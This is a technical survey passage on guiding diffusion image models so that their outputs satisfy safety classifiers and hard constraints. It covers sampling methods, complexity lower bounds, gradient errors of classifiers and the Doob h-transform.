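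One can detect such averages by adding noise to a clean estimate, denoising it again and measuring how much it has changed. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo et al., 2026) uses this test to repair robot plans that land between two workable routes, a related failure caused by averaging the scores of overlapping plan segments. On the two-mode prior, an estimate of 0 with noise of 0.5 added usually comes back close to −2 or 2, while an estimate of 2 comes back almost unchanged. A guided sampler could use the same test to find steps where the classifier is unreliable.

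### Sampling clean candidates at each step

Decoupled annealing applies the likelihood to candidates for the clean sample instead of to their average. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Inverse Problem Solving with Decoupled Noise Annealing*, repeat three operations:

1. Compute a clean estimate x̂ from the current noisy sample x̃.
2. Run Langevin dynamics on a clean sample x, using the gradients of log p(x|x̃) and log p(y|x).
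3. Add fresh noise at the next lower level σ′ to the result.

If x̃ follows the posterior with noise added at level σ, then a clean sample drawn from p(x|x̃, y) follows the posterior itself, and adding noise to that sample at level σ′ gives a draw from the posterior at the new noise level. The calculation never uses the noisy likelihood. Successive noisy samples can also differ greatly, so the sampler can correct mistakes that would persist if it took small steps.

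The catch is that nobody knows p(x|x̃) exactly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian centered on x̂, with a variance r² that they choose by rule of thumb. The inner update is then

x ← x + η [(x̂ − x)/r² + ∇ log p(y|x)] + √(2η) ε

On the two-mode prior, the true p(x|x̃) at x̃ = 0 has two spikes, and no single Gaussian resembles it. Centering the Gaussian on the endpoint x̂ of a deterministic path, instead of on the average, reduces the problem. The path follows the unguided model down to zero noise in a few large steps. With enough steps, it ends near one of the modes from almost any starting point, so x̂ looks more like a real sample. A more accurate version uses the diffusion model's own score inside the inner loop. On a deblurring task, this version raised the run time from 65 to 462 seconds and improved the result by only 0.17 dB.

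The largest gain was in phase retrieval, which reconstructs a picture from the strengths of its spatial frequencies without their phases. On face photographs, decoupled annealing reached 30.6 dB and DPS reached 17.6 dB when the best of four attempts was counted. Lawry Aguila and colleagues use decoupled annealing to sharpen 3D brain scans and fill in diseased regions.

For these nonlinear tasks, Zhang and colleagues used 400 noise levels, with ten network evaluations and 100 inner steps at each level, for a total of 40,000 likelihood gradients per picture. These gradients take little compute when the likelihood is a simple measurement formula, but with a neural classifier they could easily take more compute than any other part of the process. The inner steps might also turn x into pictures unlike the classifier's training data, especially when r² is large and the prior constrains x only weakly.

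### Weighted populations of samples

Another approach is to accept an inaccurate gradient and correct for it afterwards. The twisted diffusion sampler, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs many samples, called particles, side by side. Each particle takes a guided step based on the clean estimate and then receives a weight:

w = [p(x̃′|x̃) L′(x̃′)] / [q(x̃′|x̃) L(x̃)]

Here p is the probability of the step under the unguided model, q is its probability under the guided one, and L and L′ are the approximate noisy likelihoods before and after the step. The ratio p/q corrects for the change guidance made to the step's probability, and L′/L raises the weight of particles whose likelihood has increased. The sampler occasionally redraws the population in proportion to the weights, which copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights.

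The correction works because most of the approximations cancel. If each particle starts with weight L at the highest noise level, multiplying by all its later weights cancels every intermediate L and leaves only the likelihood of the finished sample, which the classifier can compute exactly. As the number of particles grows, the population therefore approaches the true posterior, even if errors in the clean estimate steered the sampler wrongly at earlier steps.

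This guarantee is of little use with few particles. Suppose a noisy sample is sure to become harmless, but its blurred clean estimate scores 0.05. The sampler may drop it before the picture clears up and scores 0.95, which would raise its weight 19-fold. After repeated redrawing, the survivors may also descend from a few ancestors and look alike. Computation grows in proportion to the number of particles, and each particle still needs its guidance gradient.

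More recent work still uses a population of particles but changes how they move. *Solving Inverse Problems via Diffusion-Based Priors* (2025) presents an ensemble sampler as a way to avoid DPS-style approximations, and *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) develops particle methods for training-free guidance. Weighting can also work without gradients, as in Feynman-Kac steering, which makes it suitable for text.

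### Why classifier-free guidance needs a conditional model

Many image generators use classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate classifier. During training, the network receives most images with their condition y and the rest with a blank condition. The same network can then compute both ∇ log p_σ(x̃|y) and ∇ log p_σ(x̃), and by Bayes' rule their difference is the gradient of the log noisy likelihood.

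Classifier-free guidance works only for conditions that were included in the model's training. If the model never learned a label for the banned content, an operator cannot obtain the gradient by subtracting the unconditional score from the conditional one. De Lambilly and colleagues say they prefer Universal Guidance because classifier-free guidance requires retraining for each new set of conditions.

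### What the guidance scale means

The guidance scale s multiplies the likelihood gradient. Since s ∇ log p(y|x) is the gradient of log p(y|x)ˢ, a scale above 1 aims at the prior times the likelihood raised to the power s:

p(x) p(y|x)ˢ / Z

where Z makes the distribution add up to one. In the running example, with classifier outputs of 0.05 and 0.95, each extra unit of scale divides the odds of an offending picture by 19. Going from s = 1 to s = 2 therefore lowers the target's share of offending pictures from one in 1,900 to about one in 36,000.

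Dhariwal and Nichol needed a high guidance scale to get recognizable pictures from an unconditional ImageNet model. At s = 1, their classifier gave the requested class a probability of around 50%, but the pictures did not look like that class. An exact sampler at s = 1 would have produced typical pictures of the class, so the learned gradients were probably inaccurate. Guidance uses only the slope of the classifier's probabilities, which training does not directly optimize.

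At s = 10, the classifier's probability rose to nearly 100%, and the FID on 256 × 256 pictures fell from 33.0 to 12.0. Precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, rose from 0.56 to 0.76. Recall, the share of real pictures that the generated ones cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. When the generator was itself conditioned on class labels, the FID was better at s = 1 (4.59) than at s = 10 (9.11).

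Scaling the classifier gradient by s sharpens the classifier at each noise level, as Dhariwal and Nichol describe, but the guided sampler does not in general sample from the distribution proportional to p(x)p(y|x)ˢ. To do so, it would need the noisy likelihood of the sharpened classifier, which is the average of p(y|x)ˢ over the clean samples x that could have produced the noisy sample x̃. Scaling the gradient instead averages p(y|x) first and then raises the result to the power s. The two differ unless s = 1 or all the clean samples behind x̃ have the same likelihood.

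The running example shows the size of the error. Let q be the probability that a noisy picture will end up harmless. At s = 2, the correct gradient and the one that guidance uses are

correct: 0.9 ∇q / (0.0025 + 0.9q)

guidance: 1.8 ∇q / (0.05 + 0.9q)

Guidance pushes as hard as it should at q = 5%, but 1.8 times as hard as it should at q = 50% and only 0.4 times as hard at q = 1%. So even with a perfect noisy likelihood, the push is too weak for pictures that are almost certain to break the rule. Such pictures are common when a prompt asks for banned content.

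With a hard constraint, the likelihood is 0 or 1, so raising it to the power of the guidance scale doesn't change the target distribution. But a scale of 2 still doubles the guidance term, which was already correct at a scale of 1. The sampler then favors samples that seemed very likely to satisfy the constraint while they were still noisy, and it underrepresents allowed samples close to the boundary.

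Many implementations also rescale the gradient for numerical stability, which makes the guidance scale harder to interpret. Lee, Luo and colleagues describe their target distribution as the prior times exp(−w × loss), where w is the guidance weight, but they also divide each gradient by its largest entry. A small violation then moves the sample about as far as a serious one, and w no longer corresponds to any fixed power of the likelihood.

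## What proofs say about the cost of exact sampling

Most guidance methods approximate the noisy likelihood, and for some models a good approximation may be too slow to compute. If the prior's scores are accurate and the likelihood is correct for every clean sample, rejection sampling gives the exact posterior but can take very long. For some priors, no algorithm does much better, provided that certain cryptographic functions are secure. Faster methods with proven guarantees exist, but each either needs favorable conditions or guarantees something weaker than sampling from the posterior.

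### The cost of rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws x from the unsteered model and keeps it with probability p(y|x). The chance of drawing and keeping a particular x is p(x)p(y|x), which is proportional to the posterior, so the kept samples follow the posterior exactly. Any defects in the model also affect them. The method needs no gradients and never applies the classifier to a noisy picture.

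The average number of draws per accepted sample is 1/p(y), which is only 1.06 in the running example. For a hard constraint, p(y) is the base rate. At a base rate of 1.7%, an accepted sample takes about 59 draws on average, but there is a 36% chance that the first 59 all fail. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 175 draws.

The number of draws that rejection sampling needs grows exponentially with the number of independent conditions. If each of ten measurements rules out nine tenths of the remaining samples, only one sample in ten billion passes them all. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for noisy linear measurements. With m measurements and noise level β, rejection sampling takes roughly (C/β)ᵐ draws, where C is a constant. The proof also covers the small errors of a real diffusion sampler,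 as long as the measurement noise is much larger than those errors.

Gupta and colleagues show that no method of sampling the posterior is fast for every prior. A faster method had seemed plausible because a diffusion model with approximately correct scores can sample its prior in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of d. The posterior score at zero noise is also a sum that is easy to compute.

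### A prior that hides a one-way function

The proof uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but takes more than polynomial time to invert on typical outputs. Much of cryptography relies on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

Let s be a random string of bits, each +1 or −1, and let f be a one-way function. Take the distribution of the pair (s, f(s)) as the prior. It is easy to sample by drawing s at random and computing f(s). Now suppose we measure the second half of the pair and get z. A posterior sample is then a pair (s, z) with f(s) = z, so anyone who can sample the posterior can invert f.

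This simple version of the argument has a gap. A diffusion model needs the score at every noise level, and at moderate noise many pairs could have produced the same noisy sample. Computing the score might then require inverting f, in which case no diffusion model could represent this prior.

Gupta and colleagues close the gap by storing each bit of f(s) as a number drawn from a bell curve restricted to a fine grid with spacing ε. The grid points are the multiples of ε for a bit of +1, and are shifted by half a step for −1. The bits of s remain easy to read because each is stored as a number near +R or −R, where R is much larger than ε.

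At high noise, the two grids blur into the same bell curve. The second half of the sample then carries no information about f(s), all coordinates are independent, and the score is simple. At low noise, the signs of the first half reveal s. A network can compute f(s) from them, which determines the grid for each remaining coordinate, so the score is again simple. With R large enough and ε small enough, the two noise ranges overlap, so at every noise level at least one of the two methods works. A network of polynomial size can therefore approximate all the scores, and unconditional sampling is provably fast.

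To invert f with a posterior sampler, one encodes each bit of z as a slightly noisy point on the matching grid, gives the result to the sampler as its measurement, and reads off the signs of the first half of the output. The measurement noise is much smaller than ε, so the grids remain distinguishable. This procedure finds a valid s at least a quarter of the time, and the steps other than running the sampler take time proportional to d.

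Given accurate posterior scores at every noise level, an ordinary diffusion sampler would produce posterior samples quickly. The prior scores are easy here, so the proof also implies that the hard part is the gradient of the noisy likelihood, which no network of practical size could be trained to fit.

### The two lower bounds

The first lower bound assumes only that one-way functions exist. For any number of measurements m between d^0.01 and d/2, there is a prior that has accurate, polynomial-size score networks but whose posterior takes more than polynomial time to sample. This holds even if the sampler is allowed to fail completely on a tenth of the measurements and, on the rest, to miss by a distance of more than 0.1 in a tenth of its samples.

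The second bound makes the stronger assumption that some one-way function from m bits to m bits takes at least 2^(cm) time to invert, for some constant c > 0. Under this assumption, posterior sampling also takes time exponential in m. Rejection sampling on the same prior takes about 2^(Cm log log d) time, which is close to the best possible because log log d grows very slowly.

Both bounds apply to every algorithm, including the particle methods that converge to the true posterior as the number of particles grows. Under the first assumption, no polynomial number of particles is enough in general, and under the second, the number must be exponential.

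Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the priors in these proofs are artificial, and they conclude that any theory of why posterior sampling works in practice must make assumptions about the data.

### What the 2026 satisfiability algorithms change

The second assumption became weaker in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published new algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each. The algorithms refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(εn) time for some constant ε > 0. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) reports that the algorithms take 2^(O(n/√log n)) time when the number of clauses is proportional to n.

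Inverting f reduces to 3-SAT. The reduction writes f as a circuit of simple logic gates, with a variable for each input bit and each gate. A few clauses per gate force its variable to equal the gate's output. For an OR gate with inputs a and b and output c, three clauses suffice: "not a, or c", "not b, or c" and "a, or b, or not c". The reduction then fixes the output variables to the bits of z, so any solution contains an s with f(s) = z. One can find such an s using a program that only decides whether a solution exists, by fixing the bits of s one at a time.

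If the number of gates in the circuit is proportional to m, so is the size of the 3-SAT problem, and the new algorithms invert f in 2^(O(m/√log m)) time. This grows more slowly than 2^(cm) for every c > 0, so no function with a linear-size circuit satisfies the second assumption. Strassle and Subercaseaux extend the result to every function that a multitape Turing machine, a standard formal model of a computer, can compute in linear time. The usual translation of such a machine into 3-SAT needs about m log m variables, which would cancel the speedup, so they instead cut the computation into short blocks and try every pattern in which the machine could move between them.

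The gain disappears for functions that take somewhat longer to compute. For one that takes m log m steps, the bound of Strassle and Subercaseaux has an exponent of about m√log m, which is worse than the exponent of m for trying all 2ᵐ inputs. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) has the same limitation for graph problems whose solutions must be connected, because the natural encoding of connectedness uses about n log n variables. Gupta and colleagues need only one exponentially hard function of polynomial size, so a function that takes, say, m² steps could still support their second bound.

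Their remark on shallow networks is weakened more. They observe that the prior's score network can be shallow if f is a shallow circuit, and that many candidate one-way functions have circuits of constant depth. In such a circuit, each output bit depends on a bounded number of inputs, so the number of gates needed for m output bits is only linear in m. Such functions can still give a superpolynomial lower bound, but no longer an exponential one.

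The change is small in practice. For m equal to one million, √log m is about 4.5, so the exponent shrinks by roughly that factor, ignoring constants. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that an older conjecture, from 1990, remains plausible. The conjecture rules out algorithms that solve satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time for any constant ε > 0. Because the inversion procedure adds so little time to the sampler's, any lower bound on inverting f also applies to posterior sampling. If inverting some one-way function needed 2^(m^0.99) time, so would sampling from the posterior. The first lower bound is unaffected, since 2^(m/√log m) still grows far faster than any polynomial.

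### Log-concave priors and a rough first estimate

Langevin dynamics with exact scores samples easily from a log-concave distribution, one whose log-density curves downward everywhere. If the prior is log-concave and the measurement is linear with Gaussian noise, the posterior is log-concave too. But trained scores contain errors, and plain Langevin sampling requires large errors to be exponentially rare, while a diffusion sampler needs only a small mean squared error.

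Suppose a network's score is perfect except on one sample in a million, where it is off by 100. The root mean square error is only 0.1. The fourth root of the mean fourth power is 3.2, because higher powers give rare large errors more weight. The average of exp(error²), a typical quantity in the Langevin condition, has more than 4,000 digits.

Xun and colleagues prove that a bound on the fourth power is enough if the sampler introduces the measurement gradually. They first draw an unconditional sample with the diffusion model. They then add enough artificial noise to the measurement y that it carries almost no information about x, which makes the unconditional sample a nearly correct posterior sample. Finally, they lower the noise in stages and run Langevin dynamics at each one. Unlike BASIS, which also blurs the prior, this method changes only the measurement, so the sample stays in regions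 where the score network had training data. Rare large errors elsewhere therefore do no harm.

For a log-concave prior, the number of steps is polynomial in the dimension, the number of measurements, the signal-to-noise ratio and the desired accuracy. Accuracy is measured in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. A total variation of 0.001 would mean the sampler produces banned pictures at most 0.1 percentage points more often than the true posterior. This would be a useful guarantee for an operator, but it holds only on average over measurements and requires a log-concave prior, which pictures don't have.

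A second theorem requires the prior to be nearly log-concave only in a neighborhood of most samples, but the sampler must also receive a rough first estimate of x. Xun and colleagues give the example of points scattered closely around a circle. The density is far from log-concave overall because it has a deep dip in the middle, but it is almost log-concave within the narrow band where the points lie. The sampler uses the estimate to choose which part of the band to search.

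It also makes the one-way-function example easy. In a simplified version of the hard prior, the possible pairs (s, f(s)) are strings of zeros and ones with a little noise, and any two pairs are at least one unit apart. An estimate within a third of a unit of the true x identifies the pair, so the sampler only has to draw from one small Gaussian. Xun and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of posterior sampling may lie entirely in finding the right region.

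In medical imaging, a simpler reconstruction method can supply the estimate. There is no equivalent method for a safety rule, because countless unrelated pictures contain none of the banned content. An operator could take a picture that failed the check and search nearby for one that passes. This would keep much of the picture's composition, but it targets a different distribution from the posterior for the original prompt.

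### Settling for a slightly blurred prior

In *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo*, Parulekar, Rout and colleagues (2025) allow almost any prior but only approximate the posterior. They assume exact prior scores and a smooth, convex negative log-likelihood, such as the squared mismatch of a linear measurement.

Their sampler begins with Langevin dynamics on the likelihood and a plain Gaussian, ignoring the prior. Convexity makes this stage fast. It then brings in the prior, heavily blurred at first, and lowers the blur slowly while leaving the likelihood unchanged. In polynomial time it reaches a distribution with two properties:

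- It is close in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the posterior of a slightly blurred prior. This divergence is the average log-ratio of two densities, and when it is small the total variation is small too.
- It is close in Fisher divergence to the true posterior. The Fisher divergence is the average squared difference between two scores.

The Fisher guarantee alone would do little to ensure safety, because scores barely depend on how much probability each separate mode holds. In the earlier example with modes at −2 and 2, a sampler that put half its output in each mode would have a Fisher divergence of almost zero, even though 98% of the output should be in the mode at 2.

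The other guarantee does control the proportions, but only for the blurred prior. Apart from a rescaling, this is the "fixed likelihood" version in the earlier table, so stopping at a noise level of 0.5 would leave about twice the correct share of samples in the left mode.

The blur can also remove the relationship between the measurement and the sample. Parulekar and colleagues note that, on the one-way-function prior, enough noise makes every s equally probable whatever the measurement. A sampler can then meet its target by guessing s at random, so the theorem does not contradict the lower bound.

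The guaranteed rate is also slow. If the sampler anneals k times more slowly, the bound on the Fisher divergence shrinks by a factor of k^(3/32), so halving the bound requires annealing about 1,600 times more slowly. Actual samplers may do much better than this worst-case figure.

### Slower annealing for general likelihoods

Nitanda, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Slowly Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, drop the requirement of convexity. Their target is the prior times exp(−f), where f can be any smooth function, so −log p(y|x) from a neural classifier qualifies if the network is smooth and never outputs exactly zero. The sampler follows a path of intermediate distributions, and a factor r sets how slowly it moves along the path. With exact scores and continuous time, its final Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target is at most

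e^(T/2rα) × [e^(−rC) K₀ + A/(2r)]

where T is the length of the path, α is a constant and K₀ is the error at the start. C adds up how quickly Langevin dynamics converges to each distribution along the path. Some of them may be so hard to sample that they contribute nothing, as long as others contribute enough. A measures how fast probability has to move along the path. Both terms in the brackets vanish as r grows, so a slow enough sampler always reaches the target if A is finite.

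However, A can be very large. Suppose one percentage point of probability has to cross a gap in one unit of time, and the density in the gap is 10⁻¹⁰. Flow equals density times speed, so the required speed is 10⁸. Averaging the squared speed over the distribution adds at least 10⁶ to A for each unit of the gap's width. For a gap one unit wide, the sampler would have to slow down by a factor of at least fifty million to bring A/(2r) down to 0.01. On the one-way-function prior, the bound must become superpolynomial in a similar way, because otherwise the sampler would invert f.

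Nitanda and colleagues prove that a sampler with discrete steps takes on the order of ε⁻⁶ iterations to reach a divergence of ε². Making the divergence 100 times smaller therefore takes a million times as many iterations.

They also propose a variant that uses the pretrained model's own motion from noise to data. Without guidance, this variant follows the prior exactly at any speed, so it only has to slow down to correct for what the likelihood adds. In one version, no correction is needed if the guidance term at every noise level is the gradient of the exact log noisy likelihood. The further the guidance is from this gradient, the slower the sampler has to run. The theorem does not give the required speed for an image classifier, whose errors are greatest at high noise.

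### When the likelihood is a content classifier

Content classifiers do not meet the convexity condition of Parulekar and colleagues. If the negative log-likelihood is convex, a classifier that accepts two pictures must also accept their pixel-by-pixel average. But adding a strong enough pattern to a banned picture hides what it shows, and so does subtracting the same pattern. Both results are harmless, yet their average is the banned picture. A classifier that is linear in the pixels could meet the condition, but it could not recognize content.

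Posterior sampling can be hard even when the prior is well-behaved. Suppose the prior is Gaussian noise, which is log-concave and trivial to sample, and the classifier accepts x only if the signs of its entries form a string s with f(s) = z. A polynomial-size network can perform this check, but sampling from the posterior requires inverting f. The theorems of Xun and colleagues avoid such cases because they allow only linear measurements. When the likelihood is a neural network, a guarantee has to assume something about that network.

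No real content filter contains a one-way function, so the lower bounds do not show that ordinary safety rules are hard to enforce. Rejection sampling limits the compute needed for any prior and any classifier, and that limit is low when most outputs meet the rule. In the Gaussian noise example, only one sample in 2ᵐ passes if f is one-to-one. Computational hardness can matter only when passing samples are this rare, which for a safety rule means prompts that almost always lead to banned content.

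For those prompts the operator can also decline to return a picture. With a base rate of 1.7% and a limit of 175 draws, about 5% of requests would return no picture, and the pictures users receive would still follow the posterior exactly. Steering can reduce the number of draws. If it raised the share of pictures that pass from 1.7% to 50%, an operator who checked every finished picture would need two draws on average instead of 59. The accepted pictures might no longer have the posterior's proportions, but they would all satisfy the classifier.

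## What proofs say about imperfect classifiers and hard constraints

The proofs about how much computation sampling takes assume the likelihood is known. In practice it comes from a trained classifier, whose errors cause two further problems. First, guidance uses only the gradient of the log-probability, which can be wrong even when the probabilities are almost right. Second, every output must satisfy a hard constraint, so even rare errors are unacceptable.

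### Accurate probabilities with inaccurate gradients

A classifier for noisy samples usually learns by minimizing cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gives to the correct label. The expected loss is a constant that depends only on the data, plus the conditional KL divergence, which measures how much the classifier's label probabilities differ from the true ones, averaged over noisy samples. A classifier with nearly the lowest possible loss therefore has nearly correct probabilities on average.

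Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove that its gradients can still be badly wrong. Their counterexample adds small, fast ripples to the true probability. For a one-dimensional version, suppose the true probability of meeting the condition is 1/2 for every x, so the correct gradient is zero. The classifier returns

p̂(y|x) = ½ (1 + a sin(x/a²)), with a = 0.01

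A classifier can estimate probabilities accurately and still have large gradient errors. Suppose the true probability of a binary label is ½ for every x, and the classifier estimates it as p̂(x) = ½(1 + a sin(x/a²)) with a = 0.01. The estimate stays between 0.495 and 0.505. The KL divergence between the true and estimated label distributions at x is about ½a² sin²(x/a²), which averages a²/4, or 0.000025. The true gradient is zero, but the gradient of log p̂ is about cos(x/a²)/a, which reaches 100 and has a mean square of 1/(2a²), or 5,000. If a shrinks by a factor of ten, the divergence becomes 100 times smaller and the mean squared gradient error 100 times larger.

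The construction works whenever the true probability is differentiable and lies strictly between 0 and 1 for some of the samples that meet the condition. At any noise level above zero, the noisy likelihood satisfies these requirements if the model can produce both allowed and forbidden samples.

Sahu and colleagues also simulated the effect in 50 dimensions. The true probability varied smoothly between 0.2 and 0.8 along one coordinate, and they added ripples of frequency n and relative size 1/√n wherever that probability was below 0.7. As n increased from 10 to 1,000, the mean squared gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300, while the divergence fell from about 0.02 to a reported 0.002. The formula for the ripples implies a final divergence of about 0.0002 instead.

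The harm a ripple does to the samples depends on the step size. Langevin dynamics with very small steps converges to the prior times p̂, and in the one-dimensional example p̂ varies by only 1% either way, so the ripple would hardly matter. A diffusion sampler takes larger steps. If a step adds noise of standard deviation b = 0.1, the ripple can move the sample by b² × 100 = 1, ten times as far as the noise typically does. The ripple moves the sample less than the noise does only if b is below 0.01, and lowering the noise level from 1 to 0 would then take more than 10,000 steps.

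### How smoothness limits the gradient error

Let u be the true log-probability minus the classifier's, so that ∇u is the guidance error. Integration by parts gives

E‖∇u‖² = −E[u (∇ log p_σ(x̃|y) · ∇u + Δu)]

where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u, and the average is over noisy versions of samples that meet the condition. An accurate classifier makes u small, but the product is small only if the derivatives are not too large. In the ripple example u is never more than about 0.01, while Δu reaches a million.

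Sahu and colleagues therefore require a classifier with two continuous derivatives, and they limit the size of its log-probability's gradient and the sum of its second derivatives. The true noisy likelihood obeys the same limits if the clean data lie in a bounded region, as pixel values do. If the conditional KL divergence is at most ε², then

mean squared guidance error ≤ C ε (d + logarithmic terms) / (σ² p(y))

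Here d is the dimension, C is a constant and p(y) is the base rate. Smoothness alone limits the error to the order of d/σ², because it keeps both gradients to about √d/σ for nearly all samples. Accuracy tightens this bound by multiplying it by ε/p(y). Since ε is the square root of the divergence, making the bound ten times smaller requires a divergence about 100 times smaller.

A slower ripple, p̂ ≈ ½(1 + ε sin(x/√ε)), shows that no proof under these conditions could give a better power of ε. With ε = 0.01, its divergence is 0.000025, the same as that of the fast ripple. But its gradient reaches only 0.1, with a mean square of 0.005, a millionth of the fast ripple's 5,000, so two classifiers with the same loss can differ greatly in how well they guide sampling.

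The conditions are hard to verify for the classifiers that an image service would use. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the conditions may not hold for typical deep networks. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, so their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off. An operator can measure the derivatives on a sample of noisy pictures, but the theorem requires bounds that hold for every input.

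Their experiments support the link between smoothness and guidance. On a mixture of two 50-dimensional Gaussians, they fitted a smooth classifier to between 200 and 5,000 examples, and the divergence and the gradient error both fell as the number of examples grew. They then trained two networks on noisy MNIST digits, one with smooth activations and one with kinked activations. The two had nearly equal accuracies (86.7% and 86.1%) and cross-entropy losses (0.4013 and 0.4018). The smooth network had much smaller gradients and second derivatives, and a separate classifier recognized the requested digit in more of the images that the smooth network guided. This is only one pair of networks, but it shows that classifiers with nearly equal losses can differ in how well they guide sampling.

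One remedy is to penalize large gradients during training, as *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (2026) does. In the one-dimensional example, the fast ripple adds 0.0000125 to the mean squared error of the predicted probability. The mean squared gradient of that probability is 1,250, so a penalty with a weight of one millionth would add 0.00125 to the loss. That is a hundred times as much as the ripple adds to the error, so training would remove the ripple.

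Sahu and colleagues also bound the error in the final samples by comparing the actual sampler with one that uses exact gradients at the same guidance scale s. The bound on the KL divergence between their outputs contains the guidance error multiplied by s²/p(y)ˢ, where p(y) is the base rate. At a scale of 2, the factor 1/p(y)ˢ is about 1.02 for a base rate of 99% and about 3,500 for a base rate of 1.7%, so the guarantee is weakest for prompts that mostly lead to banned content.

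### The Doob h-transform

An exact form of steering, which uses the h-transform, satisfies a hard constraint with probability one. Joseph Doob introduced the h-transform in 1957 as a method for conditioning random processes. Let S be the set of allowed outputs, and let h(x̃) be the probability that the unguided sampler, now at x̃, will end in S. h also depends on the current noise level.

Consider one step from x̃ to x̃′. By Bayes' rule, its probability given that the run ends in S is

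p(x̃′|x̃, run ends in S) = p(x̃′|x̃) h(x̃′) / h(x̃)

The unguided step is a Gaussian with variance b². As in classifier guidance, for a small step the factor h(x̃′) only shifts its mean, here by b² ∇ log h. Conditioning the whole run on its outcome therefore means adding ∇ log h to the score at every step. This is ordinary guidance with a hard constraint, since h is the noisy likelihood under the model's own sampler.

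The ratios h(x̃′)/h(x̃) along a run multiply to the final h divided by the initial h, because the intermediate values cancel. At zero noise, h is 1 inside S and 0 outside, so any run that ends outside S has probability zero.

Guo, Tang and Xu prove this in continuous time in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026). The outputs follow the model's distribution restricted to S, exactly as with rejection sampling, but each takes one run instead of an average of 1/ρ runs, where ρ is the base rate. Exact proportions also require drawing the starting noise in proportion to h. A sampler that starts from ordinary noise still ends in S, but in slightly different proportions. *Continuous-Time Modeling of Destination-Constrained Dynamic Systems via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) shows that the transform can even force a process to end at one prescribed value.

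The guarantee depends on a guidance gradient that can grow without limit. Suppose x must be positive, and the rest of the unguided run would only add Gaussian noise with total standard deviation σ. Then the probability of ending with a positive x is h(x̃) = Φ(x̃/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At x̃ = −0.1, the gradient of log h is about 15 when σ = 0.1, about 1,000 when σ = 0.01 and about 100,000 when σ = 0.001. Multiplying either of the last two gradients by the remaining variance σ² gives a total movement of about 0.1, just enough to reach the boundary by the end of the run.

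### Why a finite penalty gives no guarantee

Now replace the hard constraint with a penalty λ on every forbidden output, so that steering aims at the prior times exp(−λ) outside S and at the unchanged prior inside it. The share of violations in this target is

(1 − ρ) e^(−λ) / (ρ + (1 − ρ) e^(−λ))

If 1.7% of the base model's samples lie in S, the share of steered samples outside S is 28% for λ = 5 and 0.26% for λ = 10. This share falls quickly as λ grows but stays above zero for every finite λ. A penalty that grows with the distance from S is even weaker near the boundary, where it is almost zero for slight violations.

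The same limitation applies to any steering whose push stays below a fixed bound. The sampler keeps adding Gaussian noise, so a bounded push can make a possible run much rarer but not impossible. In continuous time this follows from Girsanov's theorem, which gives the ratio between a path's probabilities with and without the push. This ratio stays positive if the push is bounded.

*Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* (2025) notes that gradient penalties during sampling do not guarantee compliance and often struggle with nonconvex constraints. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) makes the same point about soft guidance and uses barrier functions to obtain a formal guarantee.

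### What happens when h is an estimate

Nobody can compute h for an image model, so a network has to learn it. Guo and colleagues run the unguided sampler many times and record whether each run ends in S. They then train a network to predict this outcome from the intermediate samples. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the probability that a run ends in S given its intermediate sample, which is h.

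Their simpler algorithm differentiates this network and uses the result as guidance, which leaves it exposed to ripples. Their other algorithm trains a second network for the gradient of h. For a short step with noise variance b², the quantity

(h(x̃′) − h(x̃)) (x̃′ − x̃) / b²

has an average close to the gradient of h, blurred by the noise of that step. The blur removes ripples much shorter than the step. With b = 0.01, it would eliminate the fast ripple of the earlier example almost completely.

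To bound the resulting error, Guo and colleagues assume that the learned ∇ log h is never off by more than η. The total variation between the sampler's output and the model's distribution restricted to S is then at most

½ g η √T

where T is the length of the run and g is the largest rate at which it adds noise. The restricted distribution contains no violations, so the same expression limits the share of violations in the output. With g = T = 1, a limit of 0.1% requires η to be at most 0.002. The bound leaves out the error from starting with ordinary noise.

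A network with bounded gradients cannot satisfy the assumption that its error stays below η everywhere, because the exact gradient outside S grows without limit as the noise falls. If the assumption held, the guarantee would be fully preserved, since by Girsanov's theorem a bounded error cannot make an impossible outcome possible. Guo and colleagues point out that their proof needs only a small mean squared error over correctly guided samples. A network can achieve this, because nearly all such samples have moved into S by the time the exact gradient outside becomes extreme. The limit on the share of violations then still holds, but the share is no longer zero. Real samplers also take a finite number of steps, and if the last one adds Gaussian noise, even an exact h can't rule out a violation.

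A further term is 3/(2ρ) times the total variation distance between the pretrained model and the real data. For a distance of 0.001 and a base rate ρ of 1.7%, it is about 0.09. This term affects realism but not compliance, because both distributions lie entirely inside S once restricted to it.

Guo and colleagues also bound the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They present this bound as better suited to rare constraints because its formula does not contain 1/ρ, but its constants still depend on how rare the constraint is. One assumption limits the average of h^(−3/2) over guided samples, and this average is at least ρ^(−3/2), or about 450 at a base rate of 1.7%. Another assumption requires log h to curve downward at some minimum rate everywhere, which fails even for a simple rule such as x > 3, because h levels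 off at 1.

A small Wasserstein distance is also weak evidence that samples satisfy a hard constraint. If every sample lay just outside the constraint boundary, the distance could be tiny even though no sample satisfied the constraint.

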